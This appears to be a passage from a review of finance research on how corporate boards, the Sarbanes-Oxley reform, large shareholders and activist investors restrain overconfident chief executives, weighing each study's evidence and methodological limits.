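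This suggests that independent boards do act against overconfident chief executives, although dismissal usually comes after at least some of the damage. The earlier version counted chief executives as overconfident if they held options on shares worth, on average, at least twice the purchase price, whether or not holding on paid off, so some of them may have been right about the company. When Kolasinski and Li applied this measure to acquisitions, it was associated with better announcement returns, whereas overconfidence should be associated with worse ones. The directors may therefore have been reacting to confidence in general as much as to mistaken confidence.

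Boards also choose the chief executive. Banerjee, Dai and colleagues (2014), in *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection*, studied 3,188 changes of chief executive between 1994 and 2011. They measured senior executives' confidence before the appointment, again from their stock options, and found that companies with more confident executives were more likely to promote someone from inside. Among internal candidates, the more confident were more likely to get the job. In a later presentation of the work, *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs*, Banerjee and colleagues estimated that a typical company had four plausible internal candidates, so each had a 25% chance on average. A candidate whose confidence was one standard deviation higher had a 30% chance.

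Boards may be choosing confident people deliberately, or they may be mistaking luck for skill. Directors who sit on several other boards have less time to distinguish luck from skill, and takeover defenses give directors less reason to try. Banerjee and colleagues found that the preference for confident candidates was strongest on busy and well-protected boards. They also found it in companies that had made many acquisitions, where directors may have wanted someone who would continue the strategy.

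But slow-growing, low-risk companies also favored confident candidates, perhaps because they needed someone to push for change. In the 2014 version of the study, large, low-risk companies gained value after such appointments, while companies with busy, protected or acquisitive boards showed no significant gain or loss. The evidence that inattentive boards are more likely to appoint overconfident people is therefore stronger than the evidence that these appointments hurt shareholders.

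### What directors need to know

High-technology companies provide a test of whether powerful directors also need to understand the business. In *When Do Firms Benefit from Overconfident CEOs?*, Kraft, Dickler and Withers used data from 1995 to 2006 on 331 of these companies, in industries such as drugs, computers, electronics and aerospace. They measured breakthrough innovation as the share of a company's patents that ranked among the 1% most cited, after adjusting for year and type of technology. On average, 3.9% of patents were breakthroughs.

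Overconfident chief executives did no better or worse than others on average, but their results depended heavily on the board. Kraft and colleagues rated a board as more powerful if it had a larger share of outside directors, a separate chair, long-serving directors relative to the chief executive, and outside directors who owned a lot of stock relative to the chief executive. They rated it as more expert if its members had served on the boards of other companies, in a range of industries, while those companies produced breakthroughs. With a board high in both power and expertise, an overconfident chief executive's company was predicted to produce 8.3 breakthroughs per 100 patents. With a powerful board that lacked expertise, the figure was 1.0. (Kraft and colleagues describe the first figure as a 128% increase over the average, but their numbers imply 113%.)

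Kraft and colleagues' explanation resembles the earlier veto example, in which a poorly informed board rejected too many good projects. Directors who do not understand a risky project may see only its cost and risk of failure, and a powerful board can force the chief executive to choose something safer. Expert directors can support the promising projects and question the rest. Expertise helped little when the board lacked power, perhaps because overconfident chief executives tend to ignore advice they are free to reject.

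However, the 8.3 and 1.0 are a statistical model's estimates for boards one standard deviation above or below average, not the actual results of two groups of companies. The claim that power without expertise does harm is also less certain than the claim that power and expertise together help. When Kraft and colleagues compared powerful, inexpert boards with boards that had neither quality, the difference just missed the 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). Promising companies may also find it easier to attract directors from other successful innovators, so expert directors could be a sign of good prospects rather than the cause.

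As in the dismissal study, the measure of overconfidence may include executives whose confidence was justified. Kraft and colleagues counted chief executives as overconfident if they repeatedly kept options when the shares were worth at least 67% more than the exercise price. They did not check whether the executives would have done better to exercise the options, and some may have known that their companies' research was promising. A separate measure based on press descriptions gave similar results even though it hardly correlated with the first (0.09), which makes it less likely that the finding depends on a quirk of the options data. But highly cited patents do not necessarily bring profits, and a board that encourages breakthroughs may not be good at preventing bad acquisitions.

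Some evidence suggests that directors' expertise also improves acquisitions. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2013) found in *The role of investment banker directors in M&A* that companies with directors who had investment banking experience made more acquisitions, and better ones. These companies paid lower premiums and advisory fees, and their shares did better both at the announcement and over the long run. The study did not separate overconfident chief executives from others, so it cannot show that bankers correct overconfidence. But boards with bankers were associated with better deals, while the strong boards in Kolasinski and Li's study were associated only with fewer. Judging boards by the number of deals they prevent would therefore miss the benefit associated with these directors.

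### Connections, discussion and female directors

Directors can also learn from other companies they oversee. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Effects of CEO Overconfidence*, studied S&P 1500 companies from 2002 to 2018 and mapped the network formed by directors who serve on several boards. Overconfident chief executives again made more acquisitions, but the link was weaker when the board was central in this network. It was weaker still when the connected companies differed widely in how much they acquired, which gave directors a broader range of experience.

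The benefit also depended on how the board worked together. Well-connected boards weakened the link more when their members had closer social ties with one another and when more of them were women. Xu and colleagues' explanation was that boards need the ability to use information as well as access to it. A director who has seen an acquisition fail elsewhere must be willing to bring it up, and the others must take it seriously. This is compatible with the experiments in which people thought less critically when they expected a like-minded audience, because directors who trust one another can still disagree, and may find it easier to do so.

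Sitting on many boards also makes directors busy, and Banerjee and colleagues found that busy boards were more likely to appoint overconfident chief executives. Outside positions could therefore help a board question a deal but leave it too little time to choose a chief executive carefully, so companies cannot simply look for the directors with the most connections. Xu and colleagues' result has the same limitation as Kolasinski and Li's, because both studies measured how much companies acquired, not how well the deals turned out.

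In *When Women Are on Boards, Male CEOs Are Less Overconfident*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2020) studied 1,629 American companies and found that male chief executives were less likely to hold on to valuable stock options when the board included women. In industries where overconfidence was common, such as pharmaceuticals, software, coal and construction, companies with at least one female director also invested less aggressively, made better acquisitions and performed better. In a sample of more than 500 companies, those with female directors did better during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

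Chen and colleagues concluded that female directors reduce the overconfidence of male chief executives. That would be an important result, since most of the other studies are only about whether a board limits the effects of overconfidence. But the same association would appear if boards with women on them chose less overconfident chief executives in the first place, or if cautious chief executives were more open to appointing women. Even if female directors do cause the difference, it could come from the way boards recruited them. A director of either sex may be more willing to question a plan if appointed from outside the chief executive's circle.

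### When directors add to the error

Directors can be overconfident too, particularly if they have recently taken part in an acquisition. People tend to credit their successes to skill and blame their failures on circumstances, and Kind and Twardawski argued that directors may treat a completed purchase as a success before anyone knows how it has turned out. They counted directors as overconfident if they had been involved in an acquisition in the previous three years as a director, chief executive or finance chief at any company. Across 468 purchases of listed companies by American buyers between 2009 and 2013, an average of 53% of the buyer's directors met this definition.

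When fewer than half of the directors were overconfident by this measure, the buyer's shares rose 1.93% relative to the market over the five days around the announcement. When most of them were, the shares fell 0.30%, but the fall was not statistically significant. After adjusting for the type of deal, the company and the chief executive's own recent deals, Kind and Twardawski still found a gap of about 1.6 percentage points.

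The board seemed to matter even more for the price. When the share of overconfident directors was ten percentage points higher, or roughly one more director, the premium was about two points higher. (The working paper's introduction gives 3.2 points, but the main results give 1.97.) The chief executive's own overconfidence had no significant effect on the premium, perhaps because boards usually decide how much to offer, which may also help explain why Hayward and Hambrick found that the board mattered so much for premiums.

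Boards may therefore cause some of what researchers blame on chief executives. When Kind and Twardawski left directors out of their analysis, a chief executive's overconfidence appeared to reduce announcement returns by 2.6 points. When they included directors, the reduction was 1.8 points. They also described Hewlett-Packard's 2010 purchase of the data storage company 3PAR under an interim chief executive. In the six months before the announcement, she sold Hewlett-Packard shares while nine directors bought them. Insiders trade for many reasons, but the case suggests enthusiasm for a deal may come from the board.

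Recent experience is a rough stand-in for overconfidence. Companies that make many acquisitions may buy the best targets first, so later deals would be worse even if everyone judged them accurately. Kind and Twardawski checked their measure against directors' trades and found that boards with more overconfident members bought more of their own company's shares, but the correlation was weak (0.11). The results also depended on the period used to measure experience. Two-year and three-year windows gave similar results, but with a four-year window the effects shrank and were no longer significant. Kind and Twardawski suggested that a longer window begins to capture useful experience, citing McDonald, Westphal and Graebner (2008), who found that directors' long experience of acquisitions was associated with slightly better deals. The published version, *Board overconfidence in mergers and acquisitions*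 (Twardawski and Kind, 2023), kept the conclusion that overconfident directors are associated with worse market reactions and higher premiums.

These results are a reason for caution about expert boards. A director who has just completed two acquisitions may be the most inclined to approve a third, even if they seem the ideal person to assess it. Directors whose experience is older and includes deals that went wrong may be a safer choice.

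Discussion can make matters worse by pushing a group that already leans one way toward a more extreme position, an effect psychologists call group polarization. Zhu (2013) found this in boards' decisions about acquisition premiums. When directors' earlier experience inclined them toward a relatively high premium, the board tended to approve an even higher one, and when it inclined them toward a low premium, the board tended to go lower. For example, if most directors were used to paying 40% above the market price, a discussion could leave them comfortable with 50%, because each heard new arguments for a view they already held.

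Such a board may encourage an overconfident chief executive instead of resisting, even if every director is independent and takes the job seriously. Polarization can also help the company when directors begin with doubts. Directors' initial beliefs may therefore matter as much as how many of them are independent. If a controlling founder has chosen directors who share his or her optimism, more discussion among them may only strengthen it.

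### Companies choose their boards

None of these studies assigned boards to companies at random. Kolasinski and Li addressed this problem most fully. They argued that no known theory predicted a hidden difference of the kind that could distort their result. They also considered whether acquisitions might affect boards, instead of the reverse. Shareholders of a company that makes many acquisitions should want an especially strong board if the chief executive is overconfident. Strong boards would then tend to occur with overconfident chief executives who make many deals, which would hide the effect Kolasinski and Li found rather than create it.

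Kolasinski and Li also tested some alternative explanations. They allowed the effect of overconfidence to vary with the company's age, debt, profitability, research spending and number of business lines, and with the chief executive's age, tenure and voting power, among other things. The estimated effect of a strong board hardly changed, which is reassuring. But it was only marginally significant to begin with, and it was not significant even at the 10% level when they allowed for tenure or voting power. These checks can also rule out only the differences they measured and others closely related to those.

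The research on appointments provides the kind of theory that Kolasinski and Li said was missing. Banerjee and colleagues suggested that a board that wants acquisitions may appoint an overconfident chief executive to pursue them. If weak boards do this more often than strong ones, overconfidence would be associated with more acquisitions under weak boards, even if strong boards never stopped a deal. Kolasinski and Li controlled for takeover defenses, one sign of a protected board, but not for how busy the directors were or how much they wanted to expand.

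Strong boards may also appoint chief executives whose overconfidence is milder. Kolasinski and Li's main measure has only two groups, so someone who slightly overrates the company falls in the same group as someone who greatly overrates it. If strong boards screen out the worst cases, overconfidence will seem to do less harm under them even if directors never reject a proposal.

Kolasinski and Li anticipated part of this objection. They argued that if strong boards try to avoid hiring overconfident people, this would support their conclusion, because directors who recognize the danger when hiring would presumably also watch for it afterward. This is a reasonable answer for shareholders of an ordinary company, who benefit whether a strong board prevents bad deals by hiring a suitable chief executive or by rejecting the deals when they are proposed.

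The distinction between restraint and hiring matters much more for a company whose founder controls the votes. The board did not choose the founder and usually cannot replace him or her, so it can help only by influencing or blocking decisions. If much of the effect Kolasinski and Li found comes from hiring, a strong board would help such a company less than it helped the companies they studied. Their sample also contains few chief executives with that much power, and the median one held about 1% of the votes. To separate restraint from hiring, researchers would need to study cases where something outside a company's control changed its board but left the same chief executive in charge.

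## A natural experiment: the Sarbanes-Oxley reform

In 2002 Congress and the American stock exchanges began requiring many companies to change their boards, often while the same chief executive stayed in charge. The reform followed accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies and was aimed mainly at dishonesty, but overconfidence may have contributed to the scandals too. *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2014) cites a claim that Enron's overconfident managers were slow to recognize their mistakes and then took risks to cover them up, while a permissive board looked on. The paper uses the reform to test whether closer oversight improves overconfident chief executives' decisions.

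### What the reform required

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires listed companies to have an audit committee, made up entirely of independent directors, to oversee the accounts and the outside auditor. The chief executive and finance chief must certify the financial statements, and under Section 404 managers must assess the company's internal controls. The law also restricted the other services that accounting firms can sell to companies they audit, and raised the penalties for fraud. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq added a rule that most directors must be independent. They exempted companies in which one person or group has more than half the votes, so founders with that much control did not have to accept an independent majority.

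Some companies, including Amazon, already met the main board requirements, while others had to recruit directors. *Powerful CEOs and Corporate Governance*, by Humphery-Jenner, Islam and colleagues, reports that a 2014 study by Armstrong, Core and Guay found that the average proportion of independent directors rose by 45% at companies that did not yet comply and hardly changed at those that already complied.

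Forced changes like these reduce the problem that companies choose their own boards, because a law takes effect on the same date for everyone, regardless of each company's plans. Atanasov and Black surveyed how researchers try to establish cause and effect and found that the few convincing strategies relied largely on outside shocks, usually legal ones.

The companies that the reform forced to change were not a random sample. They had earlier chosen boards without an independent majority, perhaps because they relied on other controls. Kay and Vojtech (2015), in *Corporate governance responses to director rule changes*, studied how companies adjusted those other controls, such as incentive pay and debt, after the reform. They concluded that companies were looking for the best combination of controls, because this explanation fitted the results better than managers protecting themselves. Some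 companies also complied without appointing anyone. According to *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017), the new definition of independence allowed them to reclassify some existing directors as independent.

### Comparing two changes

Banerjee and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. As an invented example, suppose companies with overconfident chief executives spend 9% of their assets on new equipment and buildings before a reform and 6.5% after it, while other companies go from 7% to 6%. The first group's spending fell by 2.5 percentage points, but the second group's also fell by 1 point, perhaps because the economy slowed. Subtracting the second change from the first leaves 1.5 points that the slowdown cannot explain, provided it affected both groups equally.

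The method's weak point is its assumption that the gap between the groups would have stayed the same without the reform. If overconfident chief executives ran the kind of company that a downturn hits hardest, the estimated effect of the reform would include part of the downturn's effect.

In their main tests, Banerjee and colleagues compared overconfident chief executives with others. They did not compare companies that had to change their boards with companies that did not. Humphery-Jenner and colleagues, one of whom worked on both studies, noted that the main tests do not explicitly account for how companies were governed before the reform. The evidence for a link to boards therefore depends on a separate check, described below.

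### The effect on capital spending

The sample covered about 22,000 company-years between 1992 and 2012. Banerjee and colleagues measured a chief executive's confidence by the stock options he or she could have exercised but kept. They divided the average gain available on each option by the share price, so an executive who could buy shares for $60 when they traded at $100 would score 0.4. The average score was 0.31. They also put executives in the top quarter of scores each year into a high-confidence group. Unlike Malmendier and Tate's measure, this one does not require the executive to hold an option until it expires, so it probably misclassifies more people as overconfident.

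The figures here come from the January 2014 draft. The abstract of the published version, Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda's *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance* (2015), reports the same main conclusions but puts more weight on board independence. The basic equation was:

Capital spending next year = α + β₁ × Reform + β₂ × Confidence + β₃ × (Reform × Confidence) + controls + industry and year effects + error

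Capital spending is measured as a percentage of the company's assets. "Reform" is 0 before 2002 and 1 from 2002 onward. The controls include the company's size, debt, profits and previous capital spending, and the chief executive's age, tenure and ownership. The effect of confidence is β₂ before the reform and β₂ + β₃ afterward, so β₃ is the change between the two periods.

The estimates were 1.883 for β₂ and −1.401 for β₃, which sum to 0.482, so about three quarters of the link between confidence and capital spending disappeared after the reform. These coefficients describe a rise in the confidence score from 0 to 1, which is much larger than the usual difference between executives. Compared with a chief executive at the 25th percentile of confidence (0.062), one at the 75th (0.496) would spend an extra 0.82% of the company's assets each year before the reform and an extra 0.21% afterward.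 For a company with the sample's median assets of about $1.6 billion, the extra spending falls from $13 million to $3.3 million.

Banerjee and colleagues also compared each company with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between companies. The coefficient fell from 1.450 to 0.538, a little over a third of its original size.

This evidence bears on whether boards restrain overconfident chief executives or avoid hiring them. Banerjee and colleagues reported that the results held when they excluded companies that had changed chief executive between 2001 and 2003. Replacements around the time of the reform therefore do not explain the change, although boards could have replaced overconfident chief executives later in the sample period.

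Chief executives' confidence does not seem to have fallen. The average score was about 0.35 in 1999 and 2000 and between 0.35 and 0.38 from 2004 to 2006. These figures better fit an account in which chief executives still believed in their companies about as strongly but acted on that belief less. *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance* (Ross, 2016), a summary for investment professionals, instead described the finding as a decline in overconfidence.

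### Risk, dividends, value and acquisitions

Before the reform, companies with more confident chief executives had riskier shares. Their share prices moved more with the market and also moved more for reasons specific to the company. After the reform, confidence was less strongly linked to both kinds of risk. In the analysis that compares each company with itself over time, the link with market risk shrank by about two thirds and the link with company-specific risk by more than three quarters.

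Before the reform, companies with confident chief executives, who tend to keep cash for their own projects, paid lower dividends. Afterward they no longer did. But Congress also cut the tax on dividends in 2003 (the draft gives 2001), which gave every company a reason to pay more.

Company value and profits improved as well. Banerjee and colleagues measured value as a company's market value divided by the accounting value of its assets, which averaged 1.3. In the reform period, this ratio rose by about 0.06, or roughly 5% of the average, for companies with a chief executive at the 75th percentile of confidence relative to those with one at the 25th. Annual operating profit rose by nearly 1% of assets in the same comparison. The profit result was strong in every version of the analysis. The value result was significant when the researchers compared each company with itself over time, but not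 in one of the versions that compared companies with others in their industry (p = 0.11).

Investors also changed how they valued research and capital spending. Before 2002, each dollar spent on either added less to a company's market value when the chief executive was more confident. Afterward, confidence made no detectable difference. Banerjee and colleagues took this as a sign that the cuts had fallen mainly on wasteful projects.

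Some of the cuts are harder to explain as the removal of excess. Before the reform, confident chief executives did not spend detectably more than others on marketing, administration and other overheads, yet afterwards their spending on these fell relative to everyone else's. If the reform only corrected overspending, it should have had little effect on overheads, where there was no sign of it.

The acquisition results cover about 5,000 deals and depend on the period and the measure used. Over the 21 days around the announcement, the reform made no detectable difference to how investors reacted to confident chief executives' deals. Kolasinski and Li likewise found that investors reacted no better to such deals under strong boards. The reform results looked better over about eight months, from two months before the announcement to six months after it. Before the reform, the shares of a buyer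 whose chief executive was at the 75th percentile of confidence did about 12 percentage points worse than those of a buyer at the 25th. After the reform, the gap was about 6 points. This improvement narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level (p = 0.056), and missed it by more when the researchers compared only the most confident quarter with the rest (p = 0.18).

Long-run returns are also hard to interpret with this measure of confidence. An executive's options are most valuable after the shares have done well, and researchers judge the returns after a deal against the shares' earlier performance, so a company can look disappointing simply by returning to normal after an exceptional run. This problem affects buyers' profits in the year after the deal less, and the evidence from those profits was stronger. Before the reform, confidence was associated with lower profits after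 acquisitions, but that association then disappeared (p = 0.005 for the change).

### Two placebo tests

Banerjee and colleagues also looked at companies the reform should not have affected. These companies served as a comparison group, like patients given a placebo in a drug trial.

The main placebo test used companies that already had a majority of independent directors, a fully independent audit committee, or both, in every year from 1998 to 2001. If new boards caused the changes, these companies should have changed little. The test also helps separate the effect of boards from that of the rest of the reform, because these companies still faced the new certification rules and penalties.

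The table shows how the difference between the high-confidence group and other chief executives changed after the reform. An asterisk marks estimates significant at the 5% level.

| Change after the reform | All companies | Already met at least one board requirement | Already met both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending (% of assets) | −0.350* | −0.087 | −0.147 |
| Market risk | −0.106* | −0.044 | −0.049 |
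| Company-specific risk | −0.038* | −0.044* | −0.045 |
| Value relative to industry | +0.070* | +0.069 | +0.020 |
| Operating profit relative to industry (% of assets) | +0.8* | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Dividends (% of assets) | +0.147* | +0.138* | +0.079 |

Banerjee and colleagues emphasized that most of the estimates for companies that already complied were not significant, and the published abstract describes the changes as absent there. The sizes of the estimates are more mixed. Capital spending and market risk changed less than half as much at these companies as at the others, which is consistent with new boards having an effect. But company-specific risk fell at least as much at the companies that already complied, and profits rose almost as much, so something other than a new board probably caused much of those two changes.

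Several estimates for compliant companies may also have missed significance only because the samples were small, at about 2,400 to 4,900 company-years compared with 17,000 to 19,000 for the full sample. For capital spending at companies that met at least one requirement, the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.75 to +0.58, which includes both zero and the full-sample estimate of −0.35. The 2014 draft reports no direct test of whether the change was significantly larger at companies that had to alter their boards. Its tests of compliant companies also leave out acquisitions.

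The other placebo test used the quarter of chief executives with the lowest confidence scores. For them, the reform was not associated with less investment or risk, or with better profits, acquisitions or company value. This makes it unlikely that the reform improved every chief executive's decisions by the same amount. The test does not rule out some other event that mainly affected companies whose shares had risen a lot, because chief executives with low scores rarely ran such companies.

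### Boards, penalties or pay

The draft allowed for more than one mechanism, attributing the fall in risk to more independent boards and audit committees "and/or" to the requirement for more disclosure. A chief executive who risks prosecution for false accounts might also become more careful about everything, whoever sits on the board.

Small companies could delay complying with Section 404, so researchers can compare them with companies that could not. In *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?*, Albuquerque and Zhu (2018) studied a sample of small companies. The published abstract reports no fall in investment or other risk-taking at those that had to comply. Internal controls therefore seem an unlikely cause of the drop in capital spending, though most companies in Banerjee and colleagues' sample were much larger. Gao and Zhang (2018) used the same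 exemption and found that companies subject to Section 404 produced fewer patents and received fewer citations to them, so the rule may have discouraged some kinds of risk but not others.

Pay could be another mechanism. Hillier and colleagues (2021), in *How did the Sarbanes Oxley Act affect managerial incentives*, found that companies whose managers received more of their pay in shares and options took more risk through acquisitions before the reform, and that this link weakened afterward. Since Banerjee and colleagues identify overconfidence from options, a change in how executives respond to options could look like a change in how overconfident ones behave. Their best evidence against this explanation is that the results held in a test limited to options with very large gains. The value of such options depends little on how volatile the shares are, so their holders have little to gain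 from extra risk. The results also held for a measure based on press articles, except that the decline in capital spending was not significant (p = 0.17).

### The end of the boom

The reform came soon after the dot-com crash, when investors had lost interest in expansion. Chief executives who had been spending heavily would probably have cut back even without the reform, and many of them would have held valuable options.

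To answer this objection, Banerjee and colleagues ranked confidence within each year, so that a market-wide fall would not reclassify confident executives as cautious. They left out 2000 and 2001, then high-technology companies, and then narrowed the sample to 1998–2004 and 1999–2003, and reported that the results held each time. These checks make it unlikely that the technology crash alone explains the results. But leaving out the crash does not remove the contrast between the optimistic late 1990s and the more cautious years that followed, and investors and lenders in other industries may also have become stricter. Banerjee and colleagues also counted 2002 as a reform year, although regulators did not approve the exchanges' rules on board majorities until 2003.

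Timing is a problem for nearly all research on the reform. Litvak argued in *Defensive Management* that a test within the United States cannot rule out other causes, because the law applied to every American public company. Litvak instead studied foreign companies traded in the United States, only some of which had to comply.

Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter (2010), in *Sarbanes-Oxley and corporate risk-taking*, also compared American companies with foreign ones and found a relative decline in risk-taking at the American companies. According to *Treasury & Risk* magazine's 2007 article *Sarbanes-Oxley*, an early draft compared 4,239 American companies with 989 British ones between 1995 and 2005. American companies had spent a larger share of their assets on research, and the gap shrank after the law passed. Since the dot-com crash affected both countries, this suggests that something specific to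 the United States reduced risk-taking. The size of the decline was also related to companies' boards before the reform. In a published discussion of the study, *The chilling effect of Sarbanes-Oxley*, the reviewer praised the analysis but advised caution because the question is hard to answer.

In *The Trouble with Instruments*, Atanasov and Black re-examined a leading study of the independence rules and stressed that the companies a law affects need to resemble the comparison companies before the law takes effect. Companies with confident chief executives already differed from the rest in how much they invested and how risky their shares were, so Banerjee and colleagues had to rely on statistical controls to make the groups comparable.

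### Good projects lost

Less investment and less risk are not benefits in themselves. Goel and Thakor predicted that the reform would give investors more precise information but reduce investment in projects. In their model, that can hurt shareholders if the chief executive is only moderately overconfident. Bargeron and colleagues thought the fall in share price volatility might show only that companies had become better at avoiding risk, not that they were better governed.

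Balsmeier, Fleming and Manso (2017), in *Independent boards and innovation*, found that companies that moved to independent boards obtained more patents and more total citations, but concentrated on crowded and familiar areas of technology. The extra citations came mainly from patents of middling importance, while the numbers of patents with many citations or none did not change significantly. Independent directors may therefore encourage steady work without producing more breakthroughs. Kraft and colleagues' results for powerful but inexpert boards may explain why.

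Other studies are more favorable. Gu and Zhang (2017) found that the reform increased both the number of patents and the citations per patent. *Estimating the effect of board independence on innovation efficiency using research quotient* reports that innovation improved much more at companies forced to add independent directors than at companies that already had enough.

Banerjee and colleagues respond to the concern about lost projects by noting that company value rose, which should not happen if boards were mostly blocking good ideas. This argument is reasonable, but value rose about as much at companies that already met one of the board requirements. Investors' valuation of research spending also improved about as much at those companies, though both estimates are imprecise. The evidence that boards reduced spending is stronger than the evidence that shareholders gained from the reduction.

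### Profits that accounting may flatter

Part of the improvement in profits may come from accounting. Hsieh, Bedard and Johnstone tested this with data from 1991 to 2009, and Johnstone described the results in *Can Reaching Corporate Income Goals Result in CEO Overconfidence?* (2015). They counted as overconfident any chief executive who at least twice held options with gains of more than 67%.

Companies can raise reported profits through accruals, which are accounting estimates of income and costs that have not yet turned into cash. For example, a company can lower its estimate of how many customers will fail to pay. After the reform, companies with overconfident chief executives were more likely than others to use accruals in this way. They also had unusually low discretionary spending, which typically includes advertising, research and training. Cutting this spending raises the current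 year's profit but may reduce later profits. Hsieh and colleagues concluded that at least some of the better performance Banerjee and colleagues had found came from actions that did not build long-term value.

This could explain why confident chief executives cut overheads on which they had not been overspending. Before the reform, however, companies with overconfident chief executives had been especially likely to meet analysts' profit forecasts exactly or beat them by a little, which often indicates that managers have adjusted the figures. The reform ended this pattern. Banerjee and colleagues also found that the companies' earnings-quality ratings from Standard & Poor's improved. In a later paper, *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues found that the reform reduced overconfident executives' risk of being sued.

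### Later tests and reforms abroad

Humphery-Jenner and colleagues came closest to repeating the study with a better comparison. They studied powerful chief executives, focusing on companies that had to change their boards and using companies that already complied as a check. After the reform, chief executives at the companies that had to change reduced capital spending, made better acquisitions and invested more in research. Their patents also became more valuable and more likely to be breakthroughs. Those at companies that already complied showed no clear shift.

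These results strengthen the case that the new directors made a difference. They barely changed when the researchers controlled for overconfidence or excluded the most overconfident chief executives, so independent directors may restrain powerful people in general, whatever the reason for their mistakes. This is more encouraging for companies with dominant leaders, but the chief executives in these studies rarely controlled the votes. The median chief executive in Banerjee and colleagues' sample owned 0.3% of the company, and directors could have dismissed almost any chief executive in the sample.

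Ross suggested repeating the overconfidence study in other countries. Many have introduced similar rules at different times, so a single event such as the dot-com crash is less likely to explain the results. According to *Board governance and investment sensitivity to stock price*, reforms in 41 countries called for more independent directors on boards and audit committees, and for someone other than the chief executive to chair the board. *Board Reforms and Firm Value* (Fauver, Hung and colleagues, 2015) found that companies became more valuable after these reforms. *Worldwide board reforms and cross-border M&A flows* (Dong, Marcato and Zheng) found that cross-border acquisitions increased. A decrease would be more likely if better boards worked mainly by stopping deals, though the new boards may have helped foreign buyers and targets trust each other. Both findings are averages across companies,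 so they don't show whether overconfident chief executives changed more than others.

Experience in Japan suggests that the supply of good directors limits what such rules can achieve. *Corporate Governance Compliance and Herding* describes companies that lost market value because they copied the leading firms in their industry by appointing outside directors. Qualified candidates were scarce, so companies appointed people who were less able to advise them, including some who already sat on several other boards. The losses were larger at small companies and at those that spent heavily on research.

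## Investors, lenders and lawsuits as monitors

Shareholders and lenders do not owe their positions to the chief executive, as some directors do, and they have their own money at stake. But most of them hear about a plan later than the directors and know less about it.

### Large shareholders

Institutional investors, such as pension funds and mutual funds, own most of the shares in large American companies. An investor with a large stake can press management privately, as well as vote or sell its shares. Ahmed and Duellman (2012), in *Managerial Overconfidence and Accounting Conservatism*, tested whether such pressure makes overconfident chief executives' accounting more conservative. Under conservative accounting, a company records likely losses promptly but records gains only when it has firm evidence of them. A chief executive who is sure that a failing project will recover may see no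 loss to record.

Ahmed and Duellman studied 14,641 company-years between 1993 and 2009, using four measures of chief executives' overconfidence and four of accounting conservatism. Overconfidence was associated with less conservative accounting in every combination of measures. Accounting also tended to become less conservative when a more overconfident chief executive took over, so the pattern does not arise only because overconfident people join companies with aggressive accounts.

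Ahmed and Duellman then compared companies with strong and weak monitoring, judged by the share of outside directors, how much stock those directors owned, whether the chief executive chaired the board, and how much of the company institutions owned. The link between overconfidence and aggressive accounting was no weaker at companies with strong monitoring. They suggested that monitors may value overconfident managers for other reasons and tolerate their accounting.

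By contrast, *The effect of managerial overconfidence on the conservatism with respect to the role of external monitoring*, published in an Iranian journal, reports that external monitoring reduced the effect of overconfidence on unconditional conservatism, which means understating assets regardless of the news. But this is weaker evidence than Ahmed and Duellman's, because the study used fast growth and high debt as signs of overconfidence. Many managers, confident or not, choose these for ordinary business reasons.

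Total institutional ownership may also be too crude a measure of monitoring. A fund with small stakes in hundreds of companies gains little from studying one acquisition and can sell its shares instead. Some evidence suggests that large, long-term institutional holders reduce overinvestment by overconfident chief executives, while other institutions do not. Ali and Tauni (2021), in *CEO overconfidence and future firm risk in China*, recommended that regulators encourage mutual funds and foreign investors in particular to hold more shares, which also suggests that the kind of institution matters.

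### Activists and shareholder votes

Activist hedge funds buy a stake in a company to change it, so they have more reason than most shareholders to oppose a bad plan. Kwon, Ahn and Kim (2021), in *The impact of shareholder intervention on overinvestment of free cash flow by overconfident CEOs*, used American data from 1996 to 2014 to study how companies spend surplus cash. They found that companies overinvested less when activist funds were involved or when investors would pay more for the votes attached to their shares, a sign that investors expected those votes to matter. Both effects were stronger under overconfident chief executives.

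This is the most encouraging result on shareholders, and the mechanism is plausible. Activists can threaten the directors' seats by persuading enough of the other shareholders, even if the chief executive disagrees. But activists choose their targets. Klement, in *Overconfident managers as a poison pill*, argued that, other things being equal, they should prefer companies whose managers are willing to listen. If so, the overconfident executives at companies with activists may have been more flexible to begin with. Kwon and colleagues matched similar companies to reduce this problem, but willingness to listen is hard to measure and therefore hard to match on.

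Activists may also have less effect on who runs a company than their reputation suggests. In *Shareholder activism*, Fidrmuc, Gorrín and Zhao analyzed 3,799 American campaigns between 2006 and 2018. The campaigns made chief executives leave sooner but did not increase the number who left within three years. An earlier departure could still prevent an expensive acquisition, though the study did not examine overconfident executives separately.

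Shareholders of American listed companies also vote on executives' pay, but these votes are advisory, and changing incentive pay does little to correct an honest mistake.

### Why feedback alone may change little

Investors who cannot overrule a chief executive can still point out mistakes. Many companies voluntarily forecast their earnings, and anyone can later compare the forecast with the result. Forecast errors are some of the clearest feedback chief executives receive, and *Making the same mistake all over again* (Chen, Crossland and Luo, 2015) tested how overconfident chief executives respond to them.

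Chen and colleagues followed more than 300 chief executives over 15 years and found that the more overconfident ones improved their forecasts less after an error. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Can Your Firm Afford an Overconfident CEO?*, Guoli Chen added that less confident chief executives were more likely to stop forecasting after a large error, while very confident ones carried on. The resistance to feedback was stronger for forecasts made long before the end of the financial year, perhaps because the chief executive had more intervening events to blame.

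Overconfident chief executives may react too little to poor company results for a similar reason. In *Biased interpretation of performance feedback*, Schumacher, Keck and Tang (2020) modeled a company's performance as the sum of outside conditions and the chief executive's ability. Overconfident chief executives overestimate their ability and therefore expect better future results.

Suppose, for example, that a company earns 7 when its target is 8.5, and that its chief executive predicts next year's earnings by averaging this year's forecast and result. An ordinary chief executive who had expected 8 now expects 7.5, which is below the target, and looks for a new approach. An overconfident one who had expected 11 now expects 9, which is above the target, and sees no need to change.

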